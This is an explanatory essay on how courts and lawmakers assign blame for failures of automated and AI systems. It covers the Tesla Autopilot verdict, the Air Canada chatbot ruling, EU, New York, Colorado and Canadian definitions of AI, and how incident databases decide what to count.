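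On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. The system limited the car to 45 miles per hour, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. In its pretrial *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida listed as undisputed that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no alert and never applied its emergency brakes.

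In a statement to NPR, Tesla blamed the crash on a distracted driver and said it "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" (WYSU, 2025).

Much of the evidence supports Tesla. In a motion filed after the trial, Tesla (2025) pointed out that a driver has to park and accept the system's limits before using the steering feature for the first time. A reminder to keep hands on the wheel appears with each later use. The owner's manual restricts the feature to highways and other limited-access roads, "with a fully attentive driver". McGee admitted that he knew he had to watch the road and stop at signs, and that he had never read the manual. Florida courts have held that an inadequate warning can't be the legal cause of an injury if the person never read it. At the roadside, McGee told the police that he had been using "cruise control", which suggests he didn't think the car could drive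 itself.

Other evidence suggests that Tesla did not enforce everything its warnings told drivers to do. Its software let McGee turn on Autopilot where the manual said not to use it. In the three months he owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, many less than ten minutes apart. He would often pull over, put the car in park, then set off again with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. McGee also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. A driver who knows he is responsible for the driving can still expect the car to prevent a crash if he briefly looks away.

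The number of warnings before the crash is unclear. In its motion, Tesla counted one audible and four visual alerts in the 75 seconds before impact. The court's pretrial order describes a visual alert about 66 seconds before impact, which warned that the cruise control would not brake, and no other until Autopilot shut itself off less than two seconds before impact.

### What the Benavides jury decided

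In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent at fault and Tesla 33 per cent. According to the Expert Institute, the jury valued the harm to Benavides's parents at $59 million and to Angulo at $70 million. Tesla's share of that $129 million was $42.57 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims.

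The jurors therefore accepted most of what Tesla said about the driver but rejected its conclusion that he was the only cause. Based on Elish's account of the moral crumple zone, one would expect the jury to put all the fault on the person nearest the controls. If it had, the same two people would have collected nothing from Tesla.

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have limited where Autopilot would work, used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and braked automatically for hazards outside the lane. Tesla replied that no car in 2019 had all three features. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla's appeal, adds that braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop for hazards that aren't there and cause a collision from behind. But General Motors was already selling a Cadillac whose assistance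 system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to monitor the driver, so two of the three features were clearly possible. The plaintiffs' experts did concede that McGee could have sped up and looked for his phone with Autopilot off.

It is unclear how much the name "Autopilot" mattered to the jury. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed a claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented the car, which was the claim closest to arguing that the label was misleading. But she let the design and failure-to-warn claims go to trial. Stempel (2025) reports that the failure-to-warn claim survived partly because drivers might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers still argued that the name showed Tesla was willing to mislead people.

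Bloom also let the jury hear some of the general remarks about Autopilot by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. McGee had not heard them, so they could not have misled him, but she admitted them as evidence of what an ordinary consumer would expect. Florida law treats a product as defective if it is less safe than that. A company's advertising can therefore count against the company even when the driver in the crash never saw the advertising. Tesla objects that this turned a trial about one accident into a trial about Musk. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can tell whether the 33 per cent reflects the name, the missing features or the 23 strikeouts.

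Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, and Electrek reported in July that Florida's attorney general was supporting the appeal. Tesla's best argument may be against the punitive damages. In another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court ruled in 2025 that the evidence did not justify punitive damages, noting that Tesla had "repeatedly warned against misuse".

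This case reached a verdict because Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million. In April 2024, Tesla had settled a suit over the death of another driver, Walter Huang, just before the trial, so no jury divided the fault. Anyone who counts verdicts to learn how juries treat "driver error" will miss the cases Tesla settled, which may be the ones it most expected to lose.

Blaming the driver is sometimes right. In July 2026 federal crash investigators found that a Tesla driver in Texas had pressed the accelerator all the way down before hitting a house and killing a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that this "overrode" Autopilot. Tesla also says that McGee "overrode" Autopilot, but he never pressed the pedal more than 20 per cent of the way, and both sides agreed that Autopilot stays on at that level. Autopilot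 was no longer limiting the car's speed, but it was still steering. "Overrode" can therefore describe a driver who took full control or one who changed a single setting and left the rest to the car.

### California's case against the names

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of advertising its cars as if they could drive themselves. The department acted without waiting for a crash. Tesla's website had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and had described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In December 2025, after a five-day hearing before an administrative judge, the department ruled that both names were misleading. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The department instead threatened to suspend only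 the sales licence, and gave Tesla 60 days to change its use of "Autopilot" (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

Tesla complied. It had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. The word "Supervised" corrects the earlier name by accurately describing the system, but after a crash Tesla's lawyers can also cite it as one more warning that the driver ignored.

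Tesla also sued the department. In its court filing, quoted in KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026), Tesla argued that nobody could buy or use either feature without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that it did not make the car autonomous. Tesla added that the department called no consumers as witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor. heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* identifies the case as number 26STCP00629 in California's Superior Court.

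Tesla has a point about the witnesses, because evidence can show whether a name misleads people. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, asked about 2,000 American drivers about five Level 2 systems, giving only their names. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33 per cent or less for each of the other four names. This suggests that the name raises expectations. But the drivers had not seen Tesla's warnings, so the survey can't show how many buyers still believed the name after reading them.

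In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out an order that had let California buyers sue Tesla as a group for their money back, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court found no proof that all of the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

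The Tesla ruling may be the most important of 2026 for people who say that an AI label misled them, though the court did not decide whether Tesla's statements were true. Few buyers will sue alone over the price of a software package, so a company that spreads its claims across web pages, interviews and social media posts may be safer from lawsuits than one that prints the same false sentence on every box.

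### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

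In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that "in effect" Air Canada was suggesting the chatbot was a separate legal entity, "responsible for its own actions". Those words are Rivers's account of what the argument implied, though people often quote them as the airline's. He called it "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

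Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away, an argument similar to the one Tesla made from its manual. Rivers replied that a customer has no reason to think one part of a company's website is more accurate than another. The argument is stronger for Tesla, because McGee knew he was supposed to watch the road, whereas Moffatt could not have known the chatbot was wrong without checking the linked page.

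Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, which came to about C$812 with interest and fees. He did not determine whether the chatbot was AI. Air Canada had given no information about how it worked, so he described a chatbot as an automated system that answers a website visitor's questions. Decisions of this tribunal don't bind other courts, but his reasoning would apply equally to a language model, a menu of scripted answers or a page with a typing error.

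### Rules against blaming the machine

California has since written this reasoning into law. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument, as Rivers understood it, would fail under this rule.

The law depends on a definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. A benefits office defending a case would gain very little by denying that its calculator, which only follows written rules, is AI. It would then have to argue that an ordinary program had acted on its own while running rules that officials had approved.

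AB 316 would not have changed the Benavides case much, even if the crash had happened in California. Tesla argued that McGee had caused the crash and never argued that Autopilot had acted autonomously. The statute expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people. It therefore stops a company from blaming the machine but still lets it blame the driver or caseworker.

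It could even increase that exposure. In the mock-juror study by Nguyen and colleagues, some participants who learned that an AI could not bear fault shifted its share to the user or the victim instead of the company. AB 316 similarly rules out blaming the AI without specifying who should bear its share. Where the applicable law makes a company responsible for what its system does, a judge could reduce the risk by explaining that to jurors.

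Utah adopted a narrower rule in 2024. A business that breaks one of the consumer protection laws enforced by the state's Division of Consumer Protection can't defend itself by saying that generative AI "made the violative statement" or carried out the act. The rule doesn't cover other kinds of lawsuit, such as injury claims after a crash. Utah's definition of generative AI also requires "non-scripted" outputs, so it excludes chatbots that pick from prepared answers. Air Canada's chatbot may have worked that way, since Moffatt used it before ChatGPT came out. As in California, the gap probably matters little, because a company has even less chance of blaming a script its own staff wrote. In 2025 legislators postponed the expiry of Utah's AI act to July 2027.

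### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof that anyone was careless. It counts software as a product, whether or not the software is AI and whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Older products stay under the previous directive, from 1985. The European Commission had also proposed separate liability rules for AI, which would have required courts to decide what counts as AI, but it withdrew them in 2025.

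For Europe, this largely settles the question that worried lawyers about expert systems in 1990. The patient injured by a program's missing warning would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless. If the manufacturer disobeys a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court will presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, showing that it is likely can be enough for the court to presume it. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

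Under the directive, a product's name still matters as evidence of whether the product is defective. Courts consider the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account how the manufacturer presented and labelled the product. A car maker that sells "Autopilot" may therefore have to meet a higher expectation than one that sells "lane assist". According to the directive's preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, which would weaken an argument that relies on the manual, as Tesla's does.

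The directive also treats shared fault differently from Florida law. The Benavides jury found that a defect and a careless driver had together killed one bystander and injured another, and it valued the harm at $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.57 million. If a European court made the same findings under the directive, the driver's carelessness would not reduce what the manufacturer owed the bystanders. The manufacturer would owe the full $129 million and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. If the injured person were the driver, the manufacturer could still argue driver error, and the court could reduce or refuse the award.

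The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt, and it would not pay the rent of a cleaner whose benefits stopped for eleven weeks because of a faulty risk score.

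## How legal definitions decide which systems are regulated

Product liability applies after someone has been hurt, and a court then decides what the law covers. Regulation usually applies earlier, and the organisation that uses a system must first decide for itself whether the law covers it. If it concludes that a law on AI doesn't cover its software, it may never test or document the software, or tell anyone about it. After a failure, an investigator may find no record of who approved the system or what they knew. A definition applied years before a failure can therefore influence who gets the blame for it.

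### From human comparison to inference

Early policy documents often defined AI by comparing it with people. For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Krafft, Young and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2019 and examined 40 documents from governments, companies and other organisations. In one survey of 86 researchers, 65 per cent preferred a definition based on how well a system reasons or reaches its goals, rather than on how closely it resembles human thought or behaviour. But 57 per cent of the definitions in the policy documents emphasised comparison with humans. Fifteen documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

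Krafft and colleagues worried that defining AI by comparison with people would direct rules towards future machines and away from those already in use. In their survey of 98 researchers, 80 per cent agreed that automated licence plate readers are AI. Earlier research had found that city employees did not consider these devices AI, so they could have left them out of an AI inventory in good faith. The evidence is limited because the researchers surveyed volunteered through mailing lists and the documents Krafft and colleagues reviewed were ethics and policy papers rather than statutes.

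The paper recommended the OECD's definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. The European Union later chose similar wording for its AI Act. Because this wording didn't mention human intelligence, lawmakers needed another way to separate AI from ordinary software, and they settled on "inference".

### The seven elements of the EU definition

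The European Commission published guidelines on the definition in February 2025 and adopted a final text that July. They are not binding, and the Commission plans to update them (*Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*). Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements:

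1. The system is machine-based, meaning that it runs on hardware and software.
2. It has some autonomy. A program that needs a person to type in data still qualifies if nobody specifies the exact output.
3. It may adapt after deployment. Because of the word "may", a model that never changes can still be AI.
4. It has objectives, which its developers may have stated or which may only be implicit in its behaviour.
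5. It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
6. Those outputs include predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. The outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment.

Whether a system infers usually decides whether the Act covers it, because much ordinary software meets the other conditions. The benefits office's calculator runs on a machine, works out an entitlement that nobody typed in, and changes what a household receives. It probably falls outside the Act because the preamble excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

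Under the guidelines, inference can happen while developers are building a system or while people are using it. It can come from machine learning or from "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which a program draws conclusions from facts and rules that experts encoded.

The guidelines also exclude several kinds of simpler system, even though some of them infer in a narrow way. They class a program that sorts a customer database as basic data processing, and they treat one that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average as too simple to count. They also exclude some programs that use machine learning to speed up an established calculation, such as a physics simulation. A chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by fixed rules is excluded too, although chess was once a standard test of machine intelligence.

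European Commission guidance treats the fact that people have used a system "in consolidated manner for many years" as a sign that it is only basic data processing. A technique could therefore stop counting as AI as it gets older, which comes close to writing the AI effect into official guidance. Engineers usually understand an old method's weaknesses better than a new one's, but a method's age is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Robodebt, for example, harmed people through income averaging, which requires only division.

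### Three ways to build the same score

Suppose investigators at the benefits office write a rule, based on their experience, to flag claims for possible fraud. A late payslip adds 3 points, having more than one employer adds 1, and a recent change of address adds 1. The program flags any claim with 4 points or more.

A contractor could instead use logistic regression, a standard statistical method that fits a weight to each fact from past cases. The regression turns the weighted total into a score between 0 and 1:

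score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*z*)), where *z* = −2.4 + 3 × (late payslip) + (several employers) + (recent move)

Each fact counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it isn't, and exp is the exponential function. The cleaner has a late payslip and several employers, so *z* is 1.6 and the score is 0.83. Someone with only a late payslip scores 0.65. With the threshold at 0.8, the regression flags exactly the claims that have 4 points under the investigators' rule. A neural network, with thousands of weights instead of four numbers, might flag nearly the same claims.

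The neural network is AI under the Act. The investigators' rule probably isn't, because people wrote all of it, but the guidelines leave some doubt. They count early medical expert systems as AI, since those systems reason from what doctors told the programmers, but elsewhere mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". A 2026 amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, includes expert systems in a list of AI technologies for the bodies that will test high-risk products. A rule with three lines of points is unlikely to qualify as AI, but a program that chains hundreds of rules together might.

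Logistic regression is the hardest to classify. It learns from labelled examples, and the guidelines describe this as machine learning, citing fraud detection as an example. Yet the passage on exclusions names "linear or logistic regression methods". Because that passage appears under a heading about mathematical optimisation, it can be read as excluding only programs that speed up calculations, not a regression that scores people. This reading fits the rest of the document better, but a vendor who wanted to avoid the Act could quote the passage to argue that both are excluded.

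The cleaner loses the same payments whichever program the office uses. If a contractor fitted the regression and printed its weights as a points table, the table would look exactly like the investigators' rule. The guidelines include learning that happened during a system's development, so the table should still count as AI, but only the contractor's records would show where the weights came from.

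### When the EU's duties begin

The European Commission expects the vast majority of systems that meet the Act's definition of AI to face no requirements under it. The main duties apply to high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits. The European Union has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The definition and the bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025.

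For most high-risk systems already in use on the starting date, the duties apply only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A benefits office that installs its risk model in 2027 and does not change it could therefore run it for about three years without meeting the requirements. The office would also have a reason to call any change to the model a minor update.

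The 2026 amendment also gives more weight to the provider's own description. AI in a product can be high-risk if it is a "safety component", and the preamble now ties this to the purpose the provider sets for it. A system intended only for convenience or user assistance doesn't qualify, which keeps a car's voice-controlled radio out of the high-risk category. The change also gives manufacturers a reason to describe a borderline feature as "driver assistance" rather than "collision prevention", though the advantage may not last if an authority compares that description with the product's advertisements.

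### New York City and the employers who posted nothing

New York City's Local Law 144 has regulated hiring software since July 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless it has commissioned a bias audit and given the required notices (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. If it selects 30 per cent of men and 18 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 18 ÷ 30, or 0.6.

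New York City's law on automated employment decision tools covers tools derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. One comment on the draft rules, in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), asked the city to remove "data analytics" and "statistical modelling". The city kept both terms but narrowed them by requiring that a computer at least partly choose the inputs or their weights. The law would therefore not cover a points table that a recruiter made up.

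The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" someone's discretion. Under the city's rules, it does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's.

An employer can avoid meeting that test without changing the software. The law applies if the employer gives the tool's score 40 per cent of the weight and the interview and references 30 per cent each. If each gets a third, the score no longer outweighs the others and the law may not apply. But the software will still determine most of the ranking if its scores range from 1 to 10 while nearly every applicant gets 7 or 8 out of 10 for the interview and references.

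In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months. The other 373 employers in the student study didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs because a recruiter always makes the final decision. Employers don't have to announce that they are exempt, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no posted report is exempt or breaking the law, a problem the researchers named "null compliance".

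Publishing an audit can also expose an employer to legal risk, because a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a ratio of 0.6 as evidence. An employer that decides the law does not cover it has nothing to publish. Employers therefore have a motive to read the law narrowly, but this does not show how many acted on it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found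 at least 17 potential problems, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI. Applicants often didn't know that a tool had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. Weak enforcement explains part of the silence, but the potential violations the auditors found don't show what the hundreds of employers in the student study were doing.

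The city has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. It has also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) extends that study beyond the hiring tools in the 2021 law to a second category, "algorithmic tools".

### Chinook and the Canadian register

A government that lists its own AI systems also has to decide which systems count. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of more than 200 departments and agencies. About 86 per cent of the systems were for government employees rather than the public. About 44 per cent were still in development, and roughly a quarter of the entries didn't specify what data the system used.

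Chinook isn't on the list, although immigration officers use it to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. It takes information from the immigration department's main case system and displays many applications together in a spreadsheet. It can also supply standard wording for refusals and flag keywords that the department associates with risk. The department told a parliamentary committee in 2022 that Chinook uses no AI, contains no decision-making algorithms, and leaves every decision to an officer.

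Those reasons are defensible. Under the EU guidelines, software that filters and displays records would probably be basic data processing too. But the register treats simple techniques inconsistently. It includes SSAName3, a border agency tool that searches for names across databases, ranks the matches and flags travellers. Das and colleagues found that this tool draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system listed. Since the register counts name matching as AI, a reader may wonder why it leaves out keyword flagging.

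Das and colleagues can't say whether officials deliberately left Chinook out of the register or listed it under another name. They argue that its absence matters either way, because formal oversight then misses a system that affects many applicants. If Chinook flagged a word in an application and an officer then refused it, the applicant could search the register and conclude that no software had influenced the decision.

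Canada also has a directive on automated decision-making, which covers technology that assists or replaces human judgement, including systems based on fixed rules. Saying that Chinook isn't AI therefore doesn't settle whether the directive applies. The department also has to maintain that displaying, flagging and drafting don't assist an officer's judgement in the directive's sense, which is harder to defend. The directive requires departments to publish impact assessments, but an earlier study that Das and colleagues cite found public assessments for only 4 per cent of 303 automated government tools.

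### California's empty inventory

A 2023 California law ordered an inventory of the state's "high-risk automated decision systems", avoiding the word "AI". The definition covers systems that "assist or replace" human discretion in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those about jobs, health care and criminal justice. It leaves out the word "substantially", which New York's definition includes, so it should cover more systems. The state's technology department asked the other agencies what they used and reported that there were no such systems.

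CalMatters, a California news organisation, questioned this in 2025. The state's prisons use software that scores how likely a person is to offend again. In 2020 the state's unemployment agency paused about 1.1 million claims after a contractor's software scored claimants for fraud, and roughly 600,000 of the claims later proved legitimate. An agency could reply that it had stopped using a system, or that a score only informs the official who decides. The second reply is hard to defend under the definition, because a score that informs an official seems to "assist" the decision.

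The technology department relied on agencies to classify their own systems, so its figure of zero means only that they reported none. The broad wording didn't help because the agencies had a reason to read it narrowly and nobody checked their answers.

### Medical software and the doctor who can check it

The idea that human judgement can exempt software from a rule is much older than these laws. In 1987, during the boom in expert systems, the US Food and Drug Administration drafted a policy that exempted some medical software from its active oversight if the software allowed for "competent human intervention" before any effect on a patient's health. A program that suggested a drug dose to a doctor could be exempt, but one that controlled the pump delivering the drug could not.

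The agency never finalised the policy and later withdrew the draft, but Congress wrote a similar exemption into law in 2016. Software that supports a clinician's decision isn't a medical device if it meets several conditions. For example, it must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the clinician doesn't rely primarily on the software.

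The modern version is usefully stricter because it requires more than the presence of a qualified person. An expert system that prints the rules behind its advice could meet the requirement, but a neural network that gives only a number would be much less likely to. In guidance from 2022, the FDA also reasoned that a clinician can't review a recommendation properly when a decision is urgent. By that standard, the caseworker with ninety seconds per claim would hardly count as a check.

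Both versions nevertheless affect who looks responsible after a mistake. If a program is exempt because a doctor can catch its errors, an uncaught error will look like the doctor's failure. Elish found something similar in the certification of autopilots, which assumed a pilot ready to take over. The exemption may still be reasonable, since doctors have long used reference books that no regulator approved. Its safety depends on how often doctors catch the errors, which a regulator can measure by giving them cases in which the software is wrong.

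### Colorado drops "AI" from its AI law

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 that regulated "high-risk artificial intelligence systems". It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but in April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

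Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output that helps someone make a decision about an individual. The definition does not require the technology to learn or make inferences. The law applies when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision about education, work, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services.

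If an employer used each version of the points system to rank job applicants, and gave the score more weight than anything else, the three laws would probably treat them like this:

| How the score was built | EU AI Act | New York City | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff chose the points | Probably outside | Outside | Inside |
| Logistic regression | Disputed | Inside | Inside |
| Neural network | Inside | Inside | Inside |

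Under Colorado's exceptions, what a system is called can again affect whether it is regulated. The law excludes "calculators", databases, and spreadsheets that require human analysis and don't use machine learning. Legislators presumably meant pocket calculators, but a benefits office could claim the exception for a program its staff have always called "the calculator". The law also excludes activities relating to technologies used for "fraud prevention". A court could read that clause to cover all anti-fraud software or only controls that other laws require. On the broader reading, a risk model that stops someone's benefit payments would be exempt, even though public benefits are among the areas the law covers.

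The exceptions for organisations are also hard to follow. Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* says the new version extends the law to many organisations by dropping exemptions for some federally regulated ones. But most of its duties still don't apply to medical devices under FDA oversight, or to hospitals and other health organisations covered by federal privacy law, except in employment decisions. A hospital's decision-support program could therefore be exempt from FDA oversight because a doctor can check it, and from most of Colorado's law because a hospital uses it. Patients would get a general notice that the hospital uses advanced technology.

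For covered decisions, a deployer must tell people in advance that it uses such a system. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must explain the system's role in plain language. On request, it must also name the system and its developer, and offer human review where this is "commercially reasonable". A letter that gave only a score of 0.83 wouldn't be enough, which makes agency laundering harder.

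The law divides fault only in lawsuits under the state's anti-discrimination laws, where a court allocates it between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. If a rejected applicant wins $100,000 and the developer was 70 per cent at fault, the developer would owe $70,000 and the employer $30,000. The law generally voids a contract term that makes one company pay for the other's part in the discrimination, so a large vendor can't simply require its customers to accept all the blame. The law also doesn't let a court assign a share of fault to the applicant unless existing law already allows it. This gives applicants some protection against the blame leakage that Nguyen and colleagues found, in which mock jurors shifted fault to victims.

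A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". A vendor's description of its product can therefore affect its liability. If the manual and sales material describe a tool for organising CVs, and an employer uses it to reject applicants, the employer alone may be held at fault. But because the list includes advertised uses, a vendor whose brochure promises to find the best candidates can't rely on a cautious manual.

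Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving a company 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time. If few companies publish notices in 2027, this limited capacity for enforcement will be one plausible explanation.

### Choosing a definition and checking who follows it

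Broad legal definitions of AI raise the cost of compliance. Suppose a public agency has 200 programs and a full assessment takes 40 hours. Assessing all of them would take 8,000 hours, most of them spent on routine software such as room-booking tools. If the law covers only machine learning, and ten programs use it, the work falls to 400 hours. But a benefits calculator that doesn't use machine learning would then go unassessed, however many households it underpaid. The agency could instead spend an hour on each program checking whether its output can change someone's income, job or home, and fully assess only those that can. If there are 15 of these, including the calculator, the total is 800 hours, 200 for screening and 600 for assessment.

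Regulating systems by their effect seems the better starting point for decisions about people. It removes most of the incentive to call a neural network "statistics". Technique still matters when regulators choose which checks to require, because a learned model needs checks on its training data that a written rule doesn't. Technique may also matter more for risks that don't come from decisions about individuals, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems.

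An effect-based law shifts the dispute from whether a system is AI to whether it only advises staff, which investigators can test more easily than they can define intelligence. In the benefits office, claims that score 0.79 and 0.81 should be nearly alike. If caseworkers suspend 5 per cent of the first group and 95 per cent of the second, the score is determining the outcome, even if the manual leaves the decision to caseworkers. If the two rates are close, the office has good evidence that its staff use their own judgement.

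The missing audits in New York, the missing tool in Canada and the zero in California could each reflect a real exemption, a convenient reading of the law or a lack of checks, and published records rarely show which. Lawmakers could require organisations that consider their software exempt to file a short signed statement explaining why, and inspectors could check a random sample. If inspectors visited 50 of the 373 New York employers without a posted audit and found that 40 used no scoring software at all, the student study would look much less alarming. If 40 were ranking applicants by score, the city would know which employers to fine, and rejected applicants could question them.

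## What incident records count and what institutions learn

Several organisations keep public lists of failures involving AI, which researchers and governments use to judge which harms are spreading. Each list needs a rule for what to include, so whether a system is labelled AI can determine whether its failure is recorded. The label can also affect which cause people try to fix.

### Three lists and their rules

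The AI Incident Database (AIID) took aviation as its model. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) traces the database's purpose to aviation's record of becoming safer by reporting its failures. The AIID acknowledges that aviation has clear definitions, while people still argue about what AI is.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) contains the database's current rules. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which "an AI system is implicated". AI means capabilities that people associate with human intelligence, such as prediction and classification. The system around them may include written rules and human operators. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

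The guide tells editors not to count an event merely because an organisation calls its program "AI". If the allegations against the shopping app Nate are true, a worker's typing mistake there would not qualify, whatever Nate told its investors. The guide also excludes routine downtime that does no serious harm, so editors could reject the disruption to Amazon's Cost Explorer without deciding whether Kiro or its permissions caused it.

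The second list, AIAAIC, covers incidents and controversies relating to "AI, algorithms, and automation". Its definition of an incident, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), requires a sudden public event that "causes or potentially causes harm" and doesn't mention AI. A benefits calculator that underpaid a thousand households would fit whether or not anyone considered it intelligent.

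The OECD's monitor has the narrowest written definition. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, and an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Events that could plausibly lead to harm are classed separately as "hazards". A news service supplies events that it has tagged with concepts such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition", and language models, rather than human editors, sort each one as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. A story that describes a failure only as a "computer error" may never reach those models, so a reporter's choice of words can decide whether the failure is counted.

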